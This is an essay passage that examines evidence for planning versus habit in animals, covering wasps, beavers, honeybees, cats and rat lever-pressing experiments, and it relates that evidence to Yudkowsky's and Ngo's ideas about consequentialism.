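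Later results are just as mixed. Gerard Baerends got up to twenty repetitions from one species of a related genus, *Ammophila*, and Walter Teschner got no more than three or four from another species. In the most systematic study, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann tested 31 wasps by moving the prey to fifteen different positions. Twelve wasps went back inside all fifteen times, ten broke the loop by pulling the prey in from one of the new positions, five gave up looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

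The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps turn round inside the burrow so they can come out head first and grab the prey. Brockmann thought going back in was almost certainly a response to prey that easily gets stuck.

Keijzer is right that the popular story exaggerates the wasp's rigidity, but the number of times a wasp goes back inside is weak evidence of whether it plans. If the urge to go inside weakened with each repetition, the wasp would eventually stop without imagining anything, so stopping isn't evidence of a forecast. A wasp that could forecast might also keep going in, if the visit did some good.

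Keijzer's review also describes more impressive behaviour. Baerends found that a wasp may look after several nests at different stages. She inspects each one and adjusts how many caterpillars she brings it that day and even the next. This takes memory, but beyond that she would need only a fixed rule to bring more food when the larva is large and little food is left. Teschner watched a wasp whose burrow was on a steep slope, so her caterpillar kept sliding away. After six failures she grabbed it by the middle instead of the front, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned round. She passed a modest version of the same-end test, though by the seventh attempt she may just have been trying something different.

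### Beavers and the sound of water

The Swedish ethologist Lars Wilsson raised young beavers apart from their parents. Gizmodo's *How to manipulate a beaver* recounts that when he released them in running water, they built dams with the same techniques as their parents. In still or silent water, they burrowed into the mud and built nothing. But when he played the sound of running water through a loudspeaker, they built on top of the loudspeaker. Mental Floss' *The Sound of Running Water Puts Beavers in the Mood to Build* reports that they did this even on a dry concrete floor. Wilsson also ran a clear pipe through a dam, so that water escaped visibly but silently, and played the sound through a loudspeaker elsewhere. The beavers left the pipe alone and covered the loudspeaker.

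The concrete-floor experiment comes close to an outcome test, because there was no water for a dam to hold back. The beavers built anyway, so they probably weren't acting on a forecast of deeper water. In the wild, though, the sound of running water near a dam usually does mean a leak, and the beavers had no reason to suspect that this sound came from a loudspeaker.

Field studies suggest that sound plays a smaller part. *Building activity of beavers* (Żurowski, 1992) followed beavers reintroduced to two Polish lake districts. They built 27 dams at 17 sites, and people could hear flowing water at only one of those sites before there was a dam, though beavers may hear water that people can't. Sound isn't sufficient for dam building, since Żurowski found many noisy spots but no dams along one deep river with plenty of willow on its banks. He thought the main motive was safety, because a beaver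 in danger always heads for water, and that beavers might use the sound to detect damage to a dam.

On one forest brook, two groups of beavers used up the winter food around their ponds. Each group then built another dam a few dozen metres downstream, and the new pools gave them safe access to more trees. Spring floods repeatedly washed out one of these dams, and the beavers rebuilt it three times, twice in a different place.

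In *Environmental cues influence timing and location of construction activity*, Kennedy, McCreery and colleagues point out that the evidence for the running-water cue comes mainly from captive animals. They used drones to survey 20 wild colonies in Montana. The beavers began clearing trails, a stage before dam building, within a narrow range of stream flows, and preferred to build near existing canals.

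Some anecdotes describe cleverer work. The children's publisher Scholastic tells of beavers that found a pipe draining their pond and in one night packed so much mud under it that the pipe rose out of the water. They may have been covering the noise of the draining water. Emily Fairfax, one of Kennedy's co-authors, saw beavers in Colorado remove sticks from the same notch in a dam each year before the snow melted, presumably to make a spillway. Martinez Beavers' *post hoc ergo propter hoc castor*, the blog post that reprints her comment, objects that the beavers would have to know when the thaw was coming. But they might only need to respond to the season. Fairfax herself wants more research.

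The field evidence makes it hard to believe that beavers build dams just as a reflex to a noise. It doesn't establish that they forecast what a dam will do, because shallow water and a shortage of nearby food could also prompt them to build. The downstream dams are the best candidates for planning, since they are useful only for the pools they make and the trees those pools reach. An experimenter could fence off those trees and see whether the beavers still build there.

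### Honeybees and the glass wall

Honeybees normally hang their comb from the roof of a cavity and build downwards. More than two centuries ago, the Swiss naturalist François Huber discovered that they avoid attaching it to glass. When he gave a hive a glass roof, the bees built upwards from the floor, and when the floor was glass too, they built sideways from a wall. Gallo and Chittka (2018), in *Cognitive Aspects of Comb-Building in the Honeybee?*, revived these largely forgotten experiments, including one that bears directly on whether bees look ahead.

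Once the bees had started building sideways, Huber covered the wooden wall ahead of them with glass. He expected them to reach it and then struggle to attach the comb. Instead they turned the comb 90 degrees before it got there and fixed it to wood. To make the bend, they built cells two or three times wider on the outside than on the inside. Gallo and Chittka estimate that the comb was still at least 5 cm from the glass when the bees turned it, a distance that would take at least half a day to build. Huber moved the glass several times, and the bees kept changing direction.

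The bees passed the look-ahead test if they turned because they had extrapolated the comb's path and judged that it would end somewhere unsuitable. Gallo and Chittka take this possibility seriously, but they also consider a simpler explanation, that the bees had learned to avoid the sight of glass. They doubt this simpler explanation because the glass lay over wood and bees have poor eyesight. They suggest that scouts might have felt the wall and somehow reported back. They also argue that evolution can't have provided a response to glass screens, because no wild colony ever met one.

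That argument is weaker than it looks, because evolution need only have given bees a way to deal with surfaces they can't grip. Builders hang together in groups while they work. If comb tends to grow towards places where these groups have a firm hold, a slippery wall could change the comb's direction without any bee forecasting where the comb would end up. Gallo and Chittka call for someone to repeat the experiments and record what each bee does. Until then, Huber's result is promising but inconclusive.

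Recent experiments show how much bees can do with local rules. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2023), in *Sub-cell scale features govern the placement of new cells by honeybees*, found that bees line up new cells with small hollows in the wax, like the clefts between half-built cells. Gallo, Bridges and colleagues (2026), in *Honeybee comb geometry emerges from local redistribution of angular space*, tested whether bees follow a rule to build walls at 120 degrees, the angle in finished comb. They propose instead that each builder tries only to make a round cell, and that neighbouring builders push the shared walls into balance. If so, two cells built against a straight barrier should split its 180 degrees equally, at 90 degrees each. The larger angle averaged 95 degrees, close to the prediction. After the bees had worn the barrier away and built a third cell there, the angles moved to around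 120 degrees.

Bees also cope with foundations whose cells are the wrong size. In *Honeybees adapt to a range of comb cell sizes*, Gharooni-Fard, Prasanna and colleagues (2025) gave bees 3D-printed cells from half to four times the normal area. When the printed cells were three-quarters of the normal area, the bees covered 24% of them, almost exactly the quarter they needed to lose, and merged the space into cells of roughly normal size. They tilted their cells on foundations with cells up to twice the normal area and built in layers at three times, but at four times they produced no consistent pattern. The bees do well on the same-end test, but this doesn't show that any bee had the finished comb in mind, since local adjustments can add up to a regular result, as they did in the barrier experiment.

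### Hives, dams and people

In *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* (2008), Yudkowsky points out that bees build hives and beavers build dams, while people can learn to build both. People have no instinct for either, but they can find out how wax and water behave and work from there. Better evidence of foresight in bees or beavers wouldn't remove this difference. A bee that planned how to build her comb would be a consequentialist about comb, but she would still fail the cross-domain test unless she could use what she knew for a very different purpose.

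Natural selection has a wide range, having produced bees that build hives, beavers that build dams and people who can learn to build both. It passes the same-end test over long enough periods, since wings evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. It also passes the cross-domain test if only results count, because it linked the taste of a nut to surviving the winter and having young. It fails the outcome test, which requires behaviour to change at once, and it fails the look-ahead test completely.

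The main argument for calling selection an agent is that it passes those two tests. It also meets Kenton's definition from the previous section, at least loosely, because it would have produced different organisms if their traits had affected the world differently. Dennett's intentional stance works well on selection too. A biologist who asks what a strange organ is for, as if somebody had wanted it to do something, often finds the answer, but could hardly reconstruct the history of births and deaths that produced the organ.

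Natural selection makes no forecasts, which is enough to rule it out as an agent under Yudkowsky's own definition. Unlike a planner, it can't accept a loss now for a gain later, because a variant that lowers reproduction today tends to disappear before the gain arrives. It is also doubtful that selection is a single agent. *Thou Art Godshatter* notes that foxes evolve to catch rabbits while rabbits evolve to evade foxes, so there are as many evolutions as species.

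The case against treating natural selection as an agent is stronger, because doing so gives wrong predictions when circumstances change. For example, an agent that had spent millions of years trying to make people reproduce would have acted to counter contraception by now, but selection has not.

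## A cat hunting a mouse: where in an animal the planning is

In part of an online debate in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed where in a cat the planning happens. Ngo had suggested that an AI might become very good at understanding the world without becoming much of an agent. His example of impressive cognition that doesn't search for good results was the visual cortex, which processes what the eyes see. He called this processing "pattern-recognition". Yudkowsky agreed, but replied that it was no coincidence that no animal is only a visual cortex. A cat also needs something to find movements that end with a caught mouse, and he suggested that the motor cortex and the cerebellum, which help control movement, do this.

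Ngo then tried to narrow down where the planning happens. He thought the motor cortex might do roughly the reverse of what the visual cortex does. The visual cortex turns signals from the retina into something like "that is a cat", while the motor cortex turns something like "grab that cup" into signals for the muscles. If neither plans, the planning should happen in between, after the cat has recognised the mouse and before its motor cortex works out the movements.

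Yudkowsky answered that the whole agent is everything between the cat's eyes seeing the mouse and its limbs moving to catch it. He called the whole cat "a baby consequentialist" because it gets similar results even when its surroundings vary, which is the same-end test. He accepted that the visual cortex contributes less to this than the rest of the cat does. But he warned that someone could inspect every neuron, find no consequentialism in any of them and wrongly conclude that the cat had none.

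He also doubted Ngo's boundary on anatomical grounds, though he admitted that his neuroanatomy was rusty. The motor cortex may pass signals on to the cerebellum, in which case it isn't the last stage. An experiment gives another reason for doubt, because it showed that some skilled movement, at least in rats, doesn't depend on the motor cortex. In *A robust role for motor cortex*, rats with a damaged motor cortex learned to cross a fixed row of obstacles as well as healthy rats did, and both groups soon went from cautious steps to a fast, coordinated run.

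### Catching mice without imagining the catch

Yudkowsky then said that cats "are not (obviously) (that I have read about) cross-domain consequentialists with imaginations". As the brackets show, he was going by what he had read and didn't claim to know that cats lack imagination. The phrase also combines two abilities, imagination and planning across domains, and a cat might have only the first. It might imagine where a mouse will run, and choose its pounce accordingly, without being able to plan about anything except hunting.

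If cats lack both abilities, something else must explain why they are so good at catching mice. Yudkowsky's explanation is that a failed hunt leads to small adjustments all over the cat's brain, and that the cat looks up the adjusted patterns when it hunts again. Suppose a young cat sometimes pounces from two metres away and sometimes from half a metre. It succeeds one time in ten from the longer distance and four times in ten from the shorter. Its brain stores a score for each distance. After every hunt, the score for the distance the cat used moves a tenth of the way towards 1 if it caught the mouse, or towards 0 if it missed. Over many hunts the scores settle around 0.1 and 0.4, and the cat comes to pounce from close up.

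Other scores, such as those for how low to crouch or how long to wait, change after the same hunts. The brain adjusts each score while the others are in use, so they also come to fit one another. When the next mouse appears, the cat only has to use the settings with the highest scores. Past catches and misses shaped all these scores, so they favour catching the mouse without the brain needing to represent a future catch. This is model-free choice, and the search for good settings took place over the cat's earlier hunts.

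This account can also show which parts of the cat belong to the process. Yudkowsky said that if missing a mouse doesn't change the visual cortex, it isn't part of the process. He thought people work the same way much of the time, but also search more explicitly, and that this is part of why humans, unlike cats, have spaceships.

Ngo concluded that animals have three levels of consequentialism: evolution, reinforcement learning (learning from reward and failure) and planning. Yudkowsky objected to the word "levels". He distinguished evolution from the rules that evolution built into animals because those rules used to promote reproduction. One such rule adjusts behaviour after success or failure, and another searches through imagined plans. Yudkowsky later corrected Ngo's summary, in Ngo and Yudkowsky, to make evolution the "ultimate" source and the other two its outcomes. This seems a better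 description than levels, because learning and planning are then two products of the same process, and an animal could have a lot of one and little of the other.

### A whole that plans and parts that don't

Yudkowsky is right that a whole can be an agent when none of its parts is, but this could be true of two very different cats. In one, some brain areas propose movements, others forecast the results, and others compare them, so the cat plans even though no single area does. In the other, every area looks up settings that past hunts have adjusted, and the cat forecasts nothing.

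Both cats catch mice from varied starting points, so the same-end test can't easily distinguish them. By Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital, only the first is a consequentialist, and the second is a pseudo-consequentialist. He used the word more loosely in the debate, where he called the whole cat a baby consequentialist even though his account of cats mostly describes the second.

The second cat also raises the question of how large the whole system is. Its earlier hunts and the lives of its ancestors helped select its movements. Nate Soares, who moderated the debate, paraphrased Yudkowsky as saying that the cause of the cat's apparent consequentialism is "distributed between its brain and its evolutionary history". The thermostat was similar, because an engineer had done the forecasting for it. We need experiments to find out which kind of cat real cats are.

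### Thorndike's puzzle boxes

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike published the most famous of these experiments in 1898. According to Clark (2019), he studied other animals to find the origins of human mental faculties. He shut hungry cats, most of them less than a year old, in boxes about 20 inches long and put food outside. In one box, a cat could open the door by clawing or biting a wire loop near the front. A typical cat clawed and bit at everything and tried to squeeze out until it happened to catch the loop. Thorndike let it eat, put it back and timed its next escape.

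One kitten took 160 seconds to escape the first time, then 30, then 90. Its averages over 24 trials were:

| Trials | Average time to escape |
|---|---|
| 1–6 | 64 seconds |
| 7–12 | 20 seconds |
| 13–18 | 10 seconds |
| 19–24 | 7 seconds |

Thorndike argued that a cat which had worked out what the loop did would go straight to it from then on, so its escape times would drop suddenly and stay low. He accepted that a cat might learn a very simple act in one trial without reasoning. But he found no sudden drops for complicated acts, and he thought the gradual fall represented "the wearing smooth of a path in the brain".

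Another box had a door with a thumb latch, which the cat had to press while pushing the door. Thorndike chose it because the naturalist George Romanes had described a coachman's cat that opened such a door by hanging from the handle and pressing the latch. Romanes supposed the cat had reasoned, "If a hand can do it, why not a paw?" All eight of Thorndike's cats pressed the latch while struggling, five got out, and three eventually learned to attack the latch as soon as he put them in. A cat that opens doors may therefore have learned to do so by accident.

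Two of the five cats that escaped did so several times and then failed. This is better evidence against reasoning than the gradual curves, because a cat that had understood the latch should have kept using it. Thorndike also reported that a cat that couldn't work the latch didn't learn how when someone used its paw to press the latch.

The curves are harder to interpret. Thorndike acknowledged that a cat's escape time depends on both whether it has stopped doing useless things and how precisely it does the useful one. A kitten that understood the loop after one escape but was clumsy with its paws would also have improved gradually.

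Some of the boxes also gave a cat very little to reason from. In one, the string from the loop ran outside the box, where the cat couldn't see it. In another, Thorndike opened the way out whenever the cat licked itself, a rule that a person could also have discovered only by accident. The cats learned it, though their licking shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue, for reasons Thorndike couldn't explain. His experiments are strong evidence that cats can learn useful actions without forecasting anything, but weaker evidence that cats never forecast, since an animal can't work out the effect of a mechanism it doesn't understand or can't see.

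### Strings, rattles and hidden food

A string with food on the end is a fairer test, because everything the cat needs to know is in view. *Cats and string* (Los Angeles Times, 2009) describes how the psychologist Britta Osthaus and her students tested 15 cats this way in 2009. They put treats on strings under a plastic screen, so that the cats could see the food but not reach it. All the cats got the treat when there was a single string to pull. When there were two parallel strings and only one had food on it, no cat consistently chose the right one. When the two strings crossed, one cat consistently chose the wrong string and the rest chose at random.

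The single-string test is therefore poor evidence of understanding, since a cat can pass it by pulling any string near food. Cats also like to play with string, which may have made them less careful about which one they pulled. That explanation is only partly convincing, because Albiach-Serrano, Bugnyar and Call report that primates, parrots and birds of the crow family can solve simple string problems spontaneously, while cats are among the animals that need to learn them.

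Cats did better when the clue was a sound. In 2016 Saho Takagi of Kyoto University and her colleagues shook a container in front of cats and then turned it over. Sometimes the result was physically impossible, such as when the container rattled but had nothing in it. The cats looked longer at the impossible results. Takagi concluded that cats use a "causal-logical understanding" of sounds to predict objects they can't see (quoted in Gizmodo's *Your Cat Can Grasp Some Basic Laws of Physics*). Great apes have failed similar tests, according to the mathematics magazine Plus.

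This is evidence that cats form expectations about things they can't see. Such expectations would be useful to a cat listening to a mouse behind a wall. But the cats in the experiment didn't have to use their expectations to choose anything, so it wasn't a look-ahead test.

A cat searching for hidden food has to choose where to look. In the "invisible displacement" test, an experimenter puts food in a container, moves the container behind a screen, secretly takes the food out and then shows the cat the empty container. A cat that works out where the food must be should look behind the screen. *Feline Cognition and the Role of Nutrition* reports that cats easily find food they saw disappear but fail the invisible version in most studies. They have passed versions closer to what they meet in nature. Scientific American's *What's Going On in Your Cat's Head?* cautions that their poor scores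 may be partly due to how people have tested them.

*Flexible search behavior in domestic cats (Felis catus)* (2000) examines what cats do when an object vanishes. A clever hunter might pause first, or go round the other way to meet its prey. If a cat did each of these at random half the time, it would do at least one of them on 75% of trials. The cats did at least one on 69% of trials in an unfamiliar setting and 52% in a familiar one, so there was no evidence that they used these tactics more often than chance.

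Another experiment, *Strategy planning in cats (Felis catus) in a progressive elimination task* (2003), may not have required the cats to plan. They had to empty three baited sites, and the experimenters brought them back to the start after each visit. The cats tended to choose whichever site was nearest. If the sites are one, two and three metres from the start, a cat that visits each of them once walks six metres in any order. Going to the nearest one first gets the cat some food sooner, but to do that it only has to compare distances and remember which sites it has emptied, not work out a route.

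### Stepping over things

The best evidence that a cat's brain represents something before a movement comes from walking. In *Posterior parietal cortex estimates the relationship between object and body location*, two cats walked on a treadmill while obstacles approached on a second belt. Each obstacle was visible for 5 to 7 seconds before the cat stepped over it. Even when the obstacle briefly doubled its speed shortly before the step, the cats hardly ever hit it. The researchers concluded that the posterior parietal cortex, an area towards the back of the brain, estimates where the obstacle is relative to the body.

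Cats can also do this from memory. If a cat steps over a barrier with its front legs and then stops, it remembers the barrier's height and position for many minutes and uses that memory to lift its hind legs over when it walks on. Pearson, Arbabzada and colleagues (2015), in *Leg mechanics contribute to establishing swing phase trajectories during memory-guided stepping movements*, studied how steeply the hind paw rises, which depends on the paw's distance from the barrier. They built a computer model of a cat's hind leg and drove it with joint forces calculated from three real cats. The leg's mechanics accounted for some of the difference in steepness. The brain therefore doesn't have to work out every detail of the step, which is an example of Yudkowsky's point about wholes and parts.

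A cat that remembers a barrier uses a representation of something it can't see to guide a movement. This is close to imagination, but it may need no more than a stored height and position that set how the leg moves. To pass the look-ahead test, the cat would have to represent the outcomes of different steps and choose between them. An experimenter could look for this in a cat waiting beside a mouse hole with two exits. The experimenter would record whether the cat's brain represents a pounce at each exit before it moves, then disrupt one of those representations to see whether the cat chooses differently.

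None of these experiments gave cats a chance to show cross-domain planning, so Yudkowsky's doubt about it has a different basis. Suppose a cat learned in one room that pressing a pedal releases a toy, and in another that a person will exchange fish for toys. If the cat then got hungry, pressed the pedal and carried the toy to the person, and nobody had trained it to press the pedal to get fish, it would have made a small plan across domains.

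## A rat at a lever: acting for an outcome or from habit

A hungry rat presses a lever and a food pellet drops out. For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists denied that the rat presses to get the food. Like Thorndike, they thought that a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and a response, so the sight of the lever is enough to trigger the press. Edward Tolman and others thought that rats expected the food. According to *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats* (Nelson, 2006), neither side made much progress until about 1980, when psychologists found a way to test the two theories against each other.

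### Belief and desire

In 1990 the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two conditions for calling an animal's action goal-directed. The belief criterion requires evidence that the animal knows its action leads to the outcome, which psychologists test by breaking the causal link (contingency degradation). The desire criterion requires evidence that the animal wants the outcome, which they test by devaluation. *Hierarchical Action Control* uses the strictest version of the outcome test, counting an action as goal-directed only if it responds to both changes.

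*GOALIATH*, which sets out a theory of goal-directed behaviour, objects that the criteria include some unnecessary theory. Words like "belief" may indeed suggest more than a rat has, since a rat can meet the criteria with one stored link between an action and its outcome and an up-to-date value for that outcome.

Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected instead that the tests take too little account of how animals evolved and live. Heyes and Dickinson (1995) replied in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* that evolution makes behaviour look rational in natural conditions whatever mechanism produces it. Experimenters therefore have to test an animal where its actions no longer have their usual results.

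Their example is a pigeon that pecked at a small visual signal because the signal had always come before food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so the food came back, and this made it start pecking again. The cycle happened twice in 40 trials. This doesn't fit what Allen and Bekoff had suggested, that an animal might keep approaching food in such conditions because it still gets food often enough to go on believing that approaching works, since the pigeon got food only when it didn't peck.

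### Spoiling the food

Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, found the first good evidence that rats press a lever because they want what it produces. Their experiment had three stages:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for one kind of food. They also received a second kind, which came whatever they did.
2. The experimenters gave half the rats an aversion to the lever's food and the other half an aversion to the free food. The usual method is to let a rat eat the food and then inject it with lithium chloride, which makes it ill. The rat does no pressing at this stage, because if it felt ill after pressing it might come to avoid the lever itself.
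3. The rats could press the lever again, but no food came.

The rats that had become averse to the lever's food pressed the lever less than those that had become averse to the free food. The aversions were about equally strong in both groups, so a general effect of illness can't explain the difference. The rats must have stored which food the lever produced.

An example with two levers shows why the experimenter withholds food in the last stage. Suppose lever A gives pellets, which are worth 1 to a rat, and lever B gives sugar, which is worth 0.8. The experimenter then makes the pellets worthless.

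| Lever | Stored score | Food it yields | What that food is worth now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Pellets | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | Sugar | 0.8 |

A model-free rat has only the stored scores. It hasn't pressed either lever since the pellets went bad, so it still chooses A. A model-based rat uses the last two columns and chooses B.

If food came during the test, the model-free rat would soon choose B as well. If each press moves a lever's score a tenth of the way towards the worth of what the rat receives, three spoiled pellets would lower A's score from 1 to 0.73, below B's. When no food comes, A's score falls just as fast, but it does so even in a rat whose pellets are still good, so any difference between the two rats must come from what they already know about the lever and the food.

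### How a rat finds out what food is worth

Dickinson and Balleine (1994), in *Motivational Control of Goal-Directed Action*, argue that hunger or thirst changes how much a rat values a food or drink only after the rat has learned its value by consuming it in that state. Heyes and Dickinson point out that rats that become thirsty change how much they press for sugar water only if they have drunk it while thirsty before. An experimenter who didn't know this would see rats without that experience press as before and wrongly conclude that they were pressing from habit.

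Illness can work in a similar way. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. They made some of the rats ill straight after a session with sugar, and others six hours later, too late for the illness to put them off sugar. The next day, the rats made ill straight away performed the second action less than the others, but the first action just as much. In another experiment, rats that had tasted the sugar again after the illness also performed the first action less.

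Balleine and colleagues think that cues associated with food directly influence actions close to the food, while earlier actions depend on the value the rat has learned by tasting. If so, a rat that abandons the last action before a spoiled food may not be acting on a belief about what the action does. The rats also inferred little from being ill after drinking the sugar. Whereas a person can reject sweets on seeing cockroaches in the bag, the rats' illness didn't affect the first action until they had tasted the sugar again.

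### When pressing becomes a habit

Christopher Adams had tried devaluing food a year earlier, but his rats pressed as much for spoiled pellets as for good ones. They did dislike the spoiled pellets, since they pressed less once the pellets started arriving again. In 1982 he tested whether the amount of training made the difference. Some rats earned 100 pellets and others earned 500, at one pellet per press. After he spoiled the pellets, the rats that had earned 100 pressed less than rats whose pellets were still good, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much, because their pressing had become a habit.

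Nelson describes an experiment in which Adams separated the effect of repeated pressing from that of eating the food. One group ate as many pellets as the heavily trained rats, but got most of them free, with the lever out of reach. These rats had earned no more pellets by pressing than the lightly trained rats, yet they too kept pressing for spoiled food. Exposure to the food was therefore at least part of the reason the heavily trained rats kept pressing.

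The reward schedule also affects whether a rat acts for an outcome or from habit. On a ratio schedule, each press has some chance of bringing food, so a rat that presses faster gets more. On an interval schedule, a press brings food only after some time has passed, so pressing faster adds little. In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues gave rats a short course of training on one schedule or the other. The ratio rats pressed less after the food was spoiled and the interval rats didn't, even though the experimenters had matched some of them for how often a press brought food or how long they waited between rewards.

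Other experiments suggest that overtraining doesn't reliably produce habits. Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla gave rats several actions and two rewards, and found that heavy training left them just as sensitive to the spoiled reward. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less when they had just had some. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, found that rats were sensitive after eight days of training, but not after two or sixteen. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became insensitive within six sessions when the lever slid into the cage at the start of each trial.

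To explain results like Colwill and Rescorla's, Dickinson proposes that a rat with several things to do keeps noticing that food depends on its actions, while a rat that presses one lever steadily for days hardly ever finds out what happens when it doesn't press. A 2011 experiment by Klossek, Yu and Dickinson with three- and four-year-olds supports this explanation. Some children could choose between two actions that played different film clips, while others were given one action at a time, with equal practice at each. Once the children had tired of one clip, those who had practised choosing favoured the action that played the other, while the rest used both actions equally.

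### Breaking the link between lever and food

In 1998 Dickinson and colleagues trained rats on two levers that both gave pellets. Some rats earned 120 pellets on each lever and others 360. The experimenters then added free sugar water, which arrived every 30 seconds on average. Both levers still gave pellets, but pressing one of them now delayed the sugar water. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while those with more training pressed both at similar rates.

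This fits the overtraining results, but it is weaker evidence of forecasting than devaluation. The rats received sugar and pellets throughout, so a rat without any model could have slowly learned a lower score for the lever that reduced its sugar. The devaluation test rules this out by withholding the food.

### Passing without looking ahead

A rat can also pass the devaluation test without working through the steps from lever to food. It could store a summary of where each action usually ends up, which researchers call a successor representation. The value of a situation *s* is then

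V(*s*) = Σ M(*s*, *s*′) × R(*s*′),

where the sum runs over every situation *s*′ that might follow. R(*s*′) is the reward in that situation, and M(*s*, *s*′) is how much time the learner can expect to spend there if it goes on behaving as usual, with later visits counting for less. *Learning predictive cognitive maps with spiking neurons during behavior and replays* notes that a learner can acquire M by model-free methods. If a reward then changes, it can calculate the new values immediately, as *Reward Bases* explains.

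Suppose lever A opens a left-hand box of pellets and lever B opens a right-hand box of sugar. If we ignore the discount for delay, the rat's summary is "pellets 1, sugar 0" for A and "pellets 0, sugar 1" for B. When the pellets become worthless, A scores 1 × 0 + 0 × 0.8 = 0 and B scores 0 × 0 + 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the rat chooses B without considering the boxes.

An experimenter can expose this shortcut by swapping the foods between the boxes while leaving both foods good. She puts the rat directly into each box so that it discovers the swap, then lets it choose a lever. A rat that works through the steps chooses B, because A now leads to sugar in the left box, worth 0.8, and B leads to pellets in the right box, worth 1. A rat with only the summaries chooses A, because it hasn't pressed a lever since the swap and its summary for A still contains pellets.

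*Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* describes a version for people, who learn two sequences of three stimuli that end in different rewards. The experimenters later start them at the second stimulus and swap either the rewards or the third stimuli, then ask which starting point they prefer. *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction* reports that people have difficulty when the sequence itself changes, and takes this as a sign that they rely partly on such summaries.

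A learner that plans step by step could also struggle when the sequence changes, if it is slow to update its knowledge of what leads where. In 2026, *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* compared people's choices with those of several simulated learners. One was a model-based learner that updated its knowledge of rewards at a rate of 0.9 but its knowledge of what leads where at only 0.3. Success on the swapped boxes is therefore better evidence of step-by-step planning than failure is of its absence.

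The successor representation is hard to classify under Yudkowsky's definition. A rat that uses one predicts outcomes and prefers some to others, so it seems to be a limited kind of consequentialist. But its predictions are averages of where its past behaviour has led, and it can't combine two familiar steps into a route it has never taken. When a single lever delivers a single food, the successor representation contains the same information as a model of the environment, so the experiment can't show which one a rat is using. This is one reason neuroscientists also record from the hippocampus while rats choose.

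### Two systems in the rat's brain

Brain damage can remove one kind of control and leave the other. In 2004 Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton and Bernard Balleine damaged the outer part of the dorsal striatum, a region deep in the brain, in some rats. They then gave these rats and undamaged ones enough training to normally turn lever pressing into a habit. The damaged rats still pressed less for spoiled sugar, while the undamaged rats pressed as if nothing had changed. Damage to the rear of the inner part has the opposite effect, and rats then fail to adjust their pressing when the food is spoiled or when the link between lever and food is broken.

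Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau found a similar division between two areas of the rat's prefrontal cortex. Rats with damage to the prelimbic cortex pressed from habit even after little training, while rats with damage to the infralimbic cortex still pressed for the outcome after extensive training. The researchers also let healthy rats form a habit, then temporarily shut down the infralimbic cortex. The rats became sensitive to the food's value again. So the rats still knew what the lever produced after overtraining, but something had kept that knowledge from affecting their behaviour.

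If both systems are available, the brain needs a way to choose between them. Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed in 2005 that it relies on whichever system currently gives the less uncertain estimate of an action's value. A model makes good use of a few experiences, so it is more reliable early in training, but searching it takes a lot of computation and introduces errors. Stored scores take many trials to become accurate but are then quick to use and reliable, so control shifts to them as training goes on. The shift should be slower when there are several actions and outcomes to learn about, which fits Colwill and Rescorla's results.

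Some of Nelson's own experiments fit this account too. The rats formed habits at about the time their pressing settled into a steady rate. When Nelson changed the reward schedule or the size of the reward, heavily trained rats became sensitive to the food's value again, as they should if the change made their stored scores less certain. But the results fit Dickinson's explanation equally well, since either change would also draw the rats' attention to how food depends on pressing.

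### Habits are hard to produce in people

In 2011, Daw and colleagues introduced a two-step task to measure the mixture in people. A person first chooses between two pictures. One leads to a second pair of pictures, X, seven times in ten and to a different pair, Y, the other three. The odds are reversed for the other picture. The person then picks from the second pair and may win money. Suppose she chooses the picture that usually leads to X, lands in Y by chance and wins. A model-free chooser would repeat her first choice because it won money. A model-based chooser would switch, since the other picture is more likely to take her back to Y. People's choices showed some of both patterns.

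Later work weakened this interpretation. Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Dayan showed in 2015 that a chooser could look model-based just by learning rules such as "after a win in Y, choose the right-hand picture". In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave people clearer instructions, and their choices became almost entirely model-based. Some of the apparent habit in earlier studies may have come from people who misunderstood the task. *Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* warns that current experiments sometimes fail to measure how much people use each strategy.

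Attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining them have mostly failed. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported a study of 31 people who pressed keys for snacks. Those trained for three days kept pressing for a snack after eating their fill of it, while those trained for one day cut down. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues reported five failures, two of them with Tricomi's task. In another of the five, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials for each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist, and the students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing the useless pedal.

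Two further teams failed to reproduce Tricomi's result. Most of their participants hardly adjusted to the devaluation, even after one day's training, and the teams concluded that the task creates habits very quickly. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) suspected instead that many participants still wanted the snack, perhaps to eat later. They replaced the snacks with money and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Of 107 people, 71 then clearly adjusted their key presses. The proportion was higher after three days' training (40 of 52) than after one (31 of 55), whereas overtraining should make people adjust less.

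The people who adjusted least also tended to rate the devalued outcome as more pleasant. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed the two earlier teams' data. The relationship in their own data was modest and they hadn't planned that analysis in advance, but that these people still liked the outcome is a simpler explanation than a habit that reaches full strength in a day.

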